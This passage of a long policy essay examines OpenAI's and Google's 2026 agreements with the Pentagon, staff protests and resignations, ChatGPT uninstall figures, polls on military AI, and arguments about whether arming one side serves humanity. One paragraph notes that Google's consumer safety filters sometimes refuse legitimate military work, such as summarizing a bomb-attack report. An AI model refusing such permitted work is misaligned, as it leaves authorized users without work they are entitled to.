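In the same post OpenAI wrote that it "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it". In February it had cited its ability to verify the Pentagon's conduct as a reason to trust the deal. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI checks only whether a customer follows its contract, but they give different impressions of how closely the company is watching.

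### Google's agreement

The Information reported Google's agreement with the Pentagon on 27 April 2026, and Google confirmed it the next day. The agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". A Google spokesperson described it as an extension of a contract from the previous November, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google has not published the text, so outsiders know its terms only from press reports.

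One clause covers the same two subjects as Anthropic's bans. The Next Web reports that under this clause the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home, or for autonomous weapons and their choice of targets, without "appropriate human oversight and control". The mention of target selection is more specific than anything in OpenAI's published contract.

However, the clause is probably unenforceable. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that "should not be used for" means only that a use is unwelcome, so the Pentagon would not break the contract by using the technology that way. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University, added that "appropriate human oversight" need not put a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. It is also unclear whether the words about human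 oversight apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If they do, Google has not even discouraged mass surveillance that an official supervises.

The Decoder reports that another provision denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Bullock told Nolan that Google therefore has to remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful use.

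Adjustable filters are reasonable because Google designed its filters for the public, and they will sometimes block legitimate military work, such as summarizing a report on a bomb attack. An officer who can read the report can judge better than Google whether the refusal was a mistake. But if Google promises to adjust filters on request, it has no say over which refusals are mistakes, and a filter may be the only safeguard left on a network that Google cannot monitor.

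Bullock and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, both told Nolan that Google's terms looked weaker than OpenAI's. Bullock cautioned that the public had seen less of OpenAI's contract and that the unpublished parts might undercut its assurances.

### "Nothing's changed about our principles"

Demis Hassabis was DeepMind's chief executive when Google signed. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported his move to a more scientific role that August. In February 2025, days after Google deleted its list of banned uses, he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that "Our values and our intent has not changed". That April he told Perrigo that nothing had changed about the principles. He made both remarks a year before the classified agreement, so he was not defending it, but the agreement is a good test of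 them.

Google's Pentagon deal clearly conflicts with the oldest promise. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* quotes Hassabis's account of the terms on which Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Those terms ruled out using the lab's technology for "military or intelligence purposes", and classified work for the Pentagon is likely to involve both.

In 2018 DeepMind and Hassabis also signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner, who left because of the agreement, thinks it breaks the pledge, since Google is supplying unrestricted AI to a military that wants such weapons. A defender could reply that allowing a use is different from supporting it, but that reply is less convincing because Google kept no way to find out what the Pentagon was doing.

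The agreement might have been compatible with Google's 2018 list, which did not rule out selling a general-purpose model to an army. It is harder to reconcile with the looser 2025 text, which commits Google to human oversight and due diligence, because Google has given up any veto and probably cannot see how officers use Gemini.

TechSpot reported that Hassabis was also comfortable with Google's defence work early in 2026, arguing that it made sense to support elected governments in cybersecurity and biosecurity. Most critics of military AI would accept much of that work, but the wording "any lawful government purpose" covers far more.

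### Eight suppliers

On 1 May the War Department, as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use". They were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, the startup Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, for secret information, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

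The Miami Herald reported that, according to a Pentagon official, some of the companies had active contracts while others had only agreements, with formal contracts to follow. The arrangements were therefore less settled than the announcement suggested. The Pentagon did not disclose what it was paying. One of the companies said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026).

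The Pentagon said it wanted a range of suppliers to avoid depending on any one of them. This makes sense after its dispute with Anthropic, but it also weakens any single company's limits. If OpenAI's filter blocks a request, an analyst may be able to put the same request to Gemini or Grok. OpenAI's limits would then keep OpenAI out of the work without necessarily stopping the Pentagon from doing it.

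### What each company can refuse, verify or switch off

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic, before the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Uses its contract forbids; it also says it controls its own filters | No veto over lawful operations, and it must help adjust filters on request | Two uses its contract forbade |
| Verify | Says that classifiers and cleared staff let it check | Has disclosed no means of checking | Could not see how the Pentagon used Claude |
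| Switch off | Can end the contract after a breach; has not said whether it can cut off a running model | Not disclosed | Could not switch off a deployed model |

Google's managers reassured staff that the Pentagon would get "only API access", meaning it could send requests to Gemini but would not receive the model itself. On an ordinary network, the requests would pass through Google's computers, where Google could check them. But networks for secret information have to be separate from commercial ones, so Turner guesses that Google places servers inside an isolated military data centre, in which case the requests never reach Google.

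OpenAI's models run on networks that need the same isolation. Its classifiers could work there, but only people with access to those networks could read the results. The company concedes in its July principles that its "visibility may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. OpenAI may well see more than Google does or Anthropic did, but the public has only the company's word for that. According to the Brennan Center, secrecy often keeps Congress, too, from knowing whether the military's use of AI follows the laws of war and other limits. The Pentagon has also sharply cut its testing of major weapons.

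OpenAI's right to end the contract is useful only if the company can show a breach. The evidence would be classified, and the Pentagon would probably argue that the use was lawful and therefore allowed.

Controlling the filters also became legally riskier in September, when the D.C. Circuit ruled that a developer can be a supply chain risk if it might "manipulate" a product to deny the government a function. Anthropic could not alter Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, but OpenAI says it can update the classifiers on a system already in use. If a classifier blocked a lawful order, OpenAI would fit the court's description better than Anthropic did. Google faces less risk because it has promised to adjust its filters when the government asks.

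## How employees, users and the public responded

Employees protested against the military work from 2024 onwards, and some resigned over it. Many had joined because of their company's stated purpose, so their protests are the most direct evidence of whether people stopped believing in it. But signatures on protest letters leave out employees who support the work and critics who don't sign because they fear for their jobs.

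### Letters and petitions

Nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter that circulated there in May 2024, TIME reported. They asked leaders to investigate claims that armies and weapons makers used Google's cloud, end military access to DeepMind's technology, and set up a body to prevent such use in future. They cited Google's AI principles, so they apparently still thought the company might honour them. Managers responded with assurances about weapons and mass surveillance, but Google kept its military contracts.

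Some OpenAI employees objected on internal forums after the company announced its partnership with Anduril in December 2024. The Washington Post saw some of the messages, and The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* (2024) summarizes them. Employees asked how OpenAI would keep its technology from being used against crewed aircraft, and one accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker. Others supported the deal. Executives answered that the work was purely defensive and that democracies needed the technology because authoritarian states would pursue military AI anyway. Some employees replied that the United States also arms authoritarian allies. Nobody counted how many employees objected or how many supported the deal.

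The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic prompted employees of rival companies to write a joint letter at the end of February 2026. In "We Will Not Be Divided", they urged their employers to refuse contracts that would enable mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. eWeek's *Anthropic Blacklisted, OpenAI Welcomed* gave an early count of more than 300 signatories at Google and 60 at OpenAI. The later figures in the table come from WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, a less established source.

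Google staff wrote again in April, shortly before the company's classified agreement with the Pentagon became public. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* quotes their demand that Google "reject any classified workloads", which they called the only way to guarantee that the company would not become associated with inhumane uses. This demand went much further than the February letter, since it would have ruled out even harmless classified work, such as translating a secret document. About 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly.

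| Protest | Signatures | Rough share of staff | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven letter, 2018 | About 4,000 | 5% of Alphabet | Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles |
| DeepMind letter, May 2024 | Nearly 200 | 5% of DeepMind | Assurances, but no change to contracts |
| Joint letter, February 2026 | 573 at Google, 93 at OpenAI | 0.3% of Alphabet, perhaps 2% of OpenAI | OpenAI amended its contract; Google signed one in April |
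| DeepMind petition to Jeff Dean, early 2026 | Over 250 | 6% of DeepMind or less | Dean backed Anthropic in court |
| Letter against classified work, April 2026 | Almost 600, later about 1,000 | 0.5% of Alphabet | Google kept the agreement |

The 2026 shares for Alphabet are based on an assumed workforce of about 190,000 people, most of whom do not build AI models. The figure for the petition is based on DeepMind's size in 2024, and the lab has probably grown since. Many people may have signed more than one letter, so the totals can't be added.

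OpenAI made the clearest concession of 2026. Altman apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic", as Nolan reported, and the company negotiated the March amendment on domestic surveillance. Staff were partly responsible, but users were also deleting ChatGPT at the time, and Anthropic had just shown that a developer could refuse.

### The people who left

Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over the Pentagon agreement. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) quotes her as saying that AI "has an important role in national security". She objected that OpenAI had announced the deal before properly defining its limits. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" both "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI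 replied that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Before leaving Google DeepMind, Alex Turner drafted contract limits for government work and sent them to Demis Hassabis, who passed them to senior policy staff. According to Turner's account in the newsletter Transformer, relatively junior employees reviewed the draft and the senior staff never replied. A few weeks later, Turner learned from a Signal group that Google had signed.

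Turner had put much hope in Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, whose departure would have hurt the company badly. Turner organized the petition asking Dean to fight for limits and persuaded him to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic. Dean left Google later in the year, but Turner concedes that no public information links his departure to the Pentagon deal.

More people left Google as the year went on. A director quit in June over the Pentagon contracts, according to Collins's *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026). Two DeepMind employees, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Kirsch, a researcher, told the BBC that Google's oversight was not "sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified work, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

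Liguori's objection was broader. She had worked since 2023 on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, and she stopped work the day after Google confirmed the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and holiday. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her farewell letter, in which she wrote that she no longer believed "that our technology will have a net positive impact on society". She called a world in which AI benefits humanity a fantasy. She describes her energy research as "building the nice face of the devil" in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

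Liguori had plainly lost faith in the company's purpose. Kalinowski, Turner and Kirsch objected mainly to weak limits or poor oversight, and better terms might have kept them. Their resignations are therefore good evidence that some AI researchers no longer trusted their employers to set the terms of defence work, but not that AI researchers reject all such work.

It is hard to say how many others left for similar reasons. Liguori told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticizing Google for life and that colleagues feared retaliation. Google replied that it had safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Breese reported in November that Google had reversed its position on gagging former staff after Liguori's case became public. The reversal may help outsiders learn more about future disputes, but it does not change any military contract.

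One DeepMind employee told the BBC that people early in their careers could replace those who left, producing "a changing of the guard". If that happens, future letters may attract fewer signatures because the employees most likely to sign will have left, even if nobody changes their mind.

### Why protest worked in 2018 but not in 2026

The Maven letter drew about 4,000 signatures from Google employees in 2018, and the later protest drew about 1,000. The share of employees who signed fell even further, because Google's workforce has more than doubled since 2018. The comparison is a little unfair to the later protest, because its signatures were counted a week after the agreement became public, whereas the Maven letter had been circulating for months. Even so, a larger workforce should have made it easier to collect 4,000 names.

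Google had also made it harder to organize. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Lack of awareness explains the low number of signatures better than indifference does. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon agreement or the letter, because Google had never clearly announced the deal to staff.

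Weaker bargaining power is a plausible explanation for most of the company's employees. Years of layoffs have made engineers easier to replace, and employers hope AI will do some of their work. The explanation is less convincing for DeepMind's leading researchers, whom rival laboratories would gladly hire. In May, DeepMind's British staff began trying to form the first union at a frontier AI laboratory (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). A union could give them more influence than a letter, especially if it could call a strike.

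Google left Maven in 2018 even though the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers. Google can now point out that OpenAI, xAI and others have accepted similar terms. That makes a refusal less useful, since the Pentagon will get a model anyway, but it doesn't force Google to supply one.

Political pressure made refusing military work much riskier. In 2018 Google risked losing future contracts. By April 2026 the government had punished Anthropic with a supply chain risk designation, and Google could reasonably fear the same. This helps explain why Google would not give way once it was negotiating, but not why it wanted military work. The company had deleted its list of banned uses a year before anyone threatened Anthropic, and it told staff in 2026 that it "proudly" worked with the military. Protesters in 2026 were therefore opposing a strategy the company had chosen, whereas those in 2018 had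 opposed a small contract that managers could let expire without much loss.

### Users leave ChatGPT, at least for a weekend

OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement on the evening of Friday 27 February 2026. The app analytics company Sensor Tower estimates that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT from their phones almost four times as often on Saturday as on Friday. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that uninstalls over the four days to 3 March averaged three times their level in the previous month. One-star reviews rose by 775% on Saturday. New US downloads fell by 13% that day and another 5% on Sunday.

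Anthropic gained from the dispute. US downloads of Claude rose by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, and on 2 March they overtook ChatGPT's for the first time. In-app subscription revenue also grew by about a quarter on each of the first two days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted supporters who were not among the usual critics of military AI, including Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute, who applauded Anthropic for standing up to the government.

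These percentages make the damage to OpenAI look larger than it was. Sensor Tower did not publish the number of uninstalls, and a fourfold rise from a low base can still involve a small share of users. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% on the Saturday but were only about 2% lower than a week earlier, so much of the fall was probably the usual weekend dip. Worldwide, daily use rose 3% on the Monday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times Claude's.

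Claude was also rising in the app rankings before the break with the Pentagon. It ranked 124th in Apple's US app store on 28 January and had probably reached the 20s by 22 February, two days before the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum. The dispute then seems to have pushed it to the top of the chart.

Organizers of a ChatGPT boycott called QuitGPT said that more than 2.5 million people had joined. According to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, that total combines people who cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or only shared news of the boycott. Even the full total is about 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* put the number of paying subscribers at roughly 50 million. OpenAI would have lost about 5% of them if everyone in the boycott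 had been a paying subscriber and had cancelled.

Many people had other reasons to leave ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026) treated the reaction as a consequence of siding with President Trump. StrongYes, a small website, reported that campaigners also cited contracts involving US immigration enforcement and OpenAI president Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump group. The war with Iran also began within about a day of the announcement.

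Google's experience suggests that these other factors mattered a good deal. Its April classified agreement appears to have weaker limits than OpenAI's, yet the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Nolan it was "disappointing" that the deal had drawn less public debate. If users had been reacting mainly to contract terms, Google should have suffered at least as much as OpenAI. People may have grown tired of the subject by then, or not heard of the deal, which Google barely publicized.

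Sensor Tower's figures show a sharp reaction, but they cover only the first few days, when publicity was at its height, so they cannot show whether the people who deleted ChatGPT stayed away. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term benefit to Anthropic unclear.

Outside shareholders have even less power than users to force a change at Google. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control a majority of Alphabet's votes through special shares, so an outside proposal on military use cannot pass without their support. A heavy defeat would be weak evidence of other investors' views unless the founders' votes were excluded from the count.

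### Who should decide, according to American polls

Several pollsters asked Americans about the Anthropic dispute in February and March 2026. Morning Consult conducted the *Flash Survey* (2026) for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, and the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for Americans for Responsible Innovation. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) and a survey published by the campaign group Demand Progress (2026) covered only voters. At least three of the four polls took place online.

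| Poll | Sample and date | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | 1,976 adults, 25 February | May AI companies restrict uses, or must they give the military full access? | 53% restrict, 29% full access |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2,200 adults, 6–8 March | What should the government do if a company refuses mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons? | 41% negotiate limits, 12% require the uses, 16% ban the company, 31% not sure |
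| Demand Progress | 1,251 likely voters, 6–8 March | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted military access? | 53% no |
| Change Research | 1,541 registered voters, 8–12 March | Anthropic's position or Hegseth's? | 47% Anthropic, 31% Hegseth, 21% not sure |

More people sided with Anthropic than with the government in every poll that reported both figures, but the wording probably helped the company. Change Research told voters that Anthropic's rules were meant to prevent misuse, while Hegseth wanted companies to support national defence "without conditions". The polls' sponsors also had views on the dispute. *New Poll* (Rocco, 2026) presents the Americans for Responsible Innovation results alongside a call for safeguards by the organisation's president, Brad Carson. Anthropic partly funds Carson's political group.

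Many respondents were forming an opinion as they answered. Morning Consult found that 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and only 12% had heard a lot. It interviewed them the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, so awareness probably grew later.

The dispute also divided people by party. In the Change Research poll, Democrats favoured Anthropic by 78% to 4%, while Republicans favoured Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Independents and military families both leaned towards Anthropic. Some of this split surely reflects feelings about the Trump administration. When Morning Consult asked a more general question that did not mention Anthropic or Hegseth, 65% of Republicans agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products, even if the government wants to use them differently.

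Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* asked 1,087 adults to answer aloud in their own words between 23 March and 3 April. The pollster first told them that the Pentagon "blacklisted" Anthropic for refusing to allow mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Supporters of both parties praised the refusal, and one Democrat from Ohio said it had made her more positive about Anthropic than about any other developer. The respondents' answers are reactions to that account, and many of them may not have thought about the company before.

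### Which military uses people accept

The public is less hostile to military AI in general than the polls about Anthropic might suggest. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 American adults conducted from 19 to 23 March, asked two short questions without naming a company. It found that 51% opposed "the military using AI to select military targets" and 36% supported it, while 45% supported using AI "in surveillance for security purposes" and 44% opposed it. Republicans supported both uses and Democrats opposed both. Gen Z was the most opposed generation, rejecting AI target selection by 69% to 24%.

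Respondents to the question about targets were not told whether a person would approve each strike. If they assumed one would, a slight majority opposed a use that even Anthropic's two bans would have allowed. If they imagined a machine acting alone, their view was closer to what Morning Consult found in February, when 79% said a person should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Only 21% in that survey wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, though 71% favoured researching and developing them to understand the technology and defend against enemies.

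People in other countries make a similar distinction. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. Support fell as the uses became more lethal and more automated, and the fully autonomous system was rated least appropriate in every country.

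Jungherr and colleagues describe public opinion as "conditionally permissive". People who expected AI to benefit society were the most supportive of its military use, which suggests that many judge military AI much as they judge AI in general. People who saw greater risks in AI were also somewhat more supportive, perhaps because they thought their own country would need it for protection. The survey left out countries at war, such as Ukraine, and took place before the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

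Support also depends on what people think a weapon is for and how well it works. In a 2015 American experiment described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 41% supported autonomous weapons when they were described as offensive and no more effective than existing ones. Support rose to 61% when they were described as protecting US soldiers and working better than the alternatives. The same review reports growing acceptance of autonomous military technology in Japan in 2024. In Britain, UK Defence Journal's *Polling shows Britons feel less safe than five years ago* (2026) found strong support for modernising the armed forces quickly, especially with drones, but this does not imply support for letting drones choose their own targets.

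OpenAI's old ban on "military and warfare" was therefore stricter than most people in these surveys would have wanted. They probably would not have objected to OpenAI helping an army with logistics or network defence. They would be more likely to object to the weaker limits of 2026, which do not rule out some autonomous weapons.

### Distrust that has little to do with the military

Americans were wary of AI before the Pentagon dispute. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 60% distrusted it somewhat or fully (cited in the Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI*). An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken as the dispute peaked, found strong dislike of the technology (Angelo, 2026, *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*).

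Public opinion of AI has worsened further since, but Quinnipiac's polling gives little reason to attribute this to military work. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. People also grew more worried about education and jobs, which Pentagon contracts can hardly explain. The share who expected AI to harm education rose from 54% to 64%, and the share who expected it to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%.

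Most of the public may have had little trust in the developers to begin with. In a February Morning Consult poll, 14% of respondents said they trusted AI companies most to make decisions about AI, the same share as chose the military. The most common choice was an independent scientific or ethics board, at 22%, and a quarter did not know whom to trust.

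## Can a company arm one side and still claim to serve humanity?

A company can take one side in a war and still serve humanity. The manufacturers that armed the Allies against Nazi Germany supplied only some governments, yet most people now think the whole world benefited, including Germans. But those manufacturers knew which war they were supplying. A developer that lets the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes" also supports future wars that nobody has yet tried to justify, so it needs a more general argument that it serves humanity.

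### Helping democracies to lead

OpenAI, Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all rely on something like this:

1. AI will largely determine which countries have the most military power.
2. People everywhere, including those who live under dictators, will be better off if democracies have that power.
3. Democracies will have it only if their armies and intelligence agencies use the best models.
4. A developer that supplies them therefore serves humanity.

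In October 2024, OpenAI called support for US and allied efforts "essential to our mission" of sharing AI's benefits widely. The same month, Amodei set out an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the technology's benefits to other countries that backed it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* in 2026, he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines.

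Amodei's best reason for preferring democracies concerns people who live in autocracies. A dictator today needs soldiers and police to carry out orders, and some of them will refuse. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that AI could remove this limit on a dictator's power, and that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their own government's AI. If he is right, a Chinese dissident has an interest in American military strength, though perhaps not in every use of it.

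The weakest step in the argument is the claim that democracies must give their armies the best models. Amodei himself thinks that denying China advanced chips may be the most important single measure, and a developer could support that without working on targeting. Amodei would answer that a better model in a laboratory does not stop an invasion, and that Ukraine and Taiwan need help now. That is a good reason to work on air defence or cybersecurity, but not to permit every military use the law allows.

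A race for superiority may also make everyone less safe. The physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's own security interests. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shared part of this worry. Ten days after Google deleted its list of banned uses, he said cooperation on AI "has to be international" because nations would otherwise compete, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). He had no specific plan for achieving that cooperation. Someone can want cooperation and still prepare for its failure without contradiction, but each side's preparations give the other a reason not to cooperate.

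The left-wing magazine Current Affairs calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". This is unfair to his January 2026 essay, where he ranks democracies with advanced AI as the second most worrying group of actors, behind only the Chinese Communist Party. He wants to arm them only "carefully and within limits", because they might turn the technology on their own people. The criticism is fairer about foreign policy, because most of his firm limits protect a democracy's own residents. For example, he would ban fully autonomous weapons at home but sees a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries. However, he thinks some offensive uses of such weapons should count as crimes against humanity, which would protect foreigners too.

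### From "democracies" to one government

The argument is about democracies in general, but the contracts are with the US Department of Defense, and German or Japanese voters have no say in how it uses Gemini.

OpenAI has been quite open about putting the United States first. In March 2025 Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan. Biddle (2025) pointed out in *OPEN AI'S PITCH TO TRUMP* that the word "humanity" never appears in them. The article first ran in The Intercept, which was suing OpenAI over its use of copyrighted articles to train ChatGPT.

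The observation is accurate but doesn't prove much. Lehane was addressing an administration that had just made American dominance in AI official policy, and he closed by looking forward to "AI that benefits everyone", a line Biddle also noted. Lehane's (2025) proposal is better evidence. He wanted Washington to sort countries into three tiers, with China and a few countries aligned with it "prohibited from accessing democratic AI systems". Other countries would commit to using AI "in line with democratic principles set out by the US government", so one government would decide who counts as democratic.

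That judgement can depend more on a country's alliances than on whether it holds elections. Biddle noted that the government of Abu Dhabi, an absolute monarchy, was helping to finance Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project.

Lehane also listed principles of democratic AI, including that governments should not use it "to threaten or coerce other states". The contract wording that OpenAI later published contains no such limit. Few armies could accept that limit, because armies deter attacks by threatening to retaliate.

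OpenAI replies that working with Washington serves a global end. A spokesperson told Biddle that the United States was "uniquely positioned" to shape international norms. In its programme for foreign governments, OpenAI writes that its mission is global but that close work with the US government "best advances democratic AI". OpenAI is more careful in its July 2026 principles, where it writes, "Our duty is to all of humanity", and explains that the United States has a "distinctive role" partly because American law and institutions hold the company to account. It adds that a government does not qualify as a partner just by being an American ally.

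OpenAI also works with other governments. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. These partnerships spread some of the benefits, but they don't give Japan or Germany any influence over how the Pentagon uses the same models.

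A project run jointly by several governments would fit the argument better. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on institutions for governing AI, compares development by large companies, by single national governments and by an alliance led by the United States. It finds that the alliance would raise fewer concerns about legitimacy if several democratically accountable governments formed it. Most of the world would still be outside such an alliance.

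The US government can also decide who gets to use an American model. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new Fable and Mythos models, and the company disabled them for users worldwide, Sherwood News reported. The decision evidently affected users in friendly countries too.

### What people outside the alliance are owed

Biddle quotes a former OpenAI employee who remembered foreign colleagues asking "What's going to happen to my country" once the United States had superintelligent AI. The companies have answered in two ways.

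Under Amodei's plan, countries earn a share of the benefits by joining the coalition, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join. But he acknowledges that the Chinese people have no voice in what their government does. If their access to the benefits depends on its choices, they lose out because of decisions they cannot influence. Withholding chips has a practical justification, because a data centre used to design medicines can also be used to design drones. That justification does not apply to the medicines themselves, which a coalition could share with people in any country.

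The companies also promise to restrain their customers, but these promises protect outsiders much less than residents. OpenAI's ban on mass surveillance covers people within a government's own jurisdiction, and Anthropic's contractual ban covered only Americans. States do generally recognize a need for foreign intelligence, as OpenAI observes in its July principles, but the people they spy on have not agreed to it.

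A company can help one side and still serve humanity if it gives real weight to harm to people on the other side. Someone who thinks an American victory is good for the world can still consider the death of an Iranian civilian as bad as the death of an American one. The published limits mostly do not require this, apart from OpenAI's promise not to facilitate war crimes and similar abuses.

### Elected governments and the use of force

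Supporters of "any lawful use" clauses usually argue from democracy:

1. Whoever directs the use of force should answer to the public.
2. Elected governments do, whereas companies answer to their owners.
3. A supplier that forbids lawful military uses takes part of the decision away from the government.
4. Suppliers should therefore leave the limits to the law.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute holds the strongest form of this view. He wrote in August 2026 that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". OpenAI accepts a milder form, writing in its July principles that hard choices about force and privacy belong to governments that are accountable to their publics and act within the rule of law.

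*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes "supplier boundary control", the risk that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal of service will change what an army can do in practice. For example, an officer with full legal authority to order an analysis may find that the latest model will not perform it. According to the paper, official guidance on buying AI already recommends tracking model versions, keeping the right to return to an older one and testing each new version before use.

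These measures also weaken the case against letting suppliers limit how their models are used. An army that can keep an old version running, or switch quickly to another company's model, loses little when one supplier refuses to allow a particular use. The danger to democratic control comes mainly from depending on a single supplier. NATO has also acquired the Maven Smart System, so some of America's allies face this risk from both a foreign supplier and a foreign government.

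Refusing to sell something also differs from deciding how to use it. A doctor who refuses to take part in executions does not overrule the court that passed the sentence. The same is true of a company that refuses in advance, because the government can still buy elsewhere. The comparison fails if the company cuts off a service in the middle of an operation, which a good contract would prohibit.

Whether a company can make this claim depends heavily on whether the public can hold the government to account. Voters cannot judge uses that officials keep secret. In March 2026 The Intercept complained that OpenAI and the government were withholding "the only proof that matters: the contract itself". OpenAI's principles include a useful test, that it should not deploy powerful AI "where no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use". Oversight by inspectors and congressional committees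 could meet that test without informing the public, but Congress often lacks the information too.

Anthropic's main worry about surveillance was that many of the relevant laws are older than this kind of AI. Amodei thinks the US Constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation in public places, and AI could then work out most citizens' political loyalties from the recordings.

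Supporters of the Pentagon can answer that Congress sometimes makes a decision by not passing a law. It has debated the government's purchases of personal data for years without banning them, so a company that bans them by contract is arguably overriding that decision. This argument is fair for purchases from data brokers but much weaker for uses that Congress has never heard of.

Changing the law would satisfy both sides better than a contract clause. Amodei proposes closing the gap that lets agencies buy such data, and putting autonomous weapons under a court or legal panel that could switch them off. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, though it's unclear which uses it means. But OpenAI's deference to elected lawmakers also has limits. In 2025 Lehane asked for protection from state AI laws, citing 781 bills before elected legislatures,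 though he acknowledged that overriding state law would take an act of Congress.

Even a clear law does not settle what a company should agree to do. In a March 2026 court brief supporting Anthropic, 14 Catholic scholars argued that a legal use of a tool is not always an appropriate one (Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists, 2026). In the Catholic theory of just war, a person must judge whether each act of violence is proportionate to its military goal and spares noncombatants. The scholars therefore reject autonomous weapons, however accurate, whereas Anthropic objected only to those that rely on current technology. A commander who sets a drone's target type and area in advance has made some of these judgements, but not about the particular people the drone later finds.

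None of this makes companies good substitutes for governments. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) criticizes the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to train Claude's values, partly because it covers only the general-access models. The paper calls Anthropic's acknowledgement of this "an extraordinary admission", since ethical limits matter most in military work. It also objects that such a comprehensive private document leaves little room for democratic disagreement. Extending the constitution to models used by the Pentagon would address the first objection but strengthen the second. The paper would leave the matter to legislatures, treaties and the public.

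The scholarship therefore supports the premise that companies lack the authority to govern military AI, but it doesn't follow that they must supply every lawful use until somebody else governs it. Amodei worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and wants checks on both. A supplier's refusal is a crude check on governments.

### Restraint from inside

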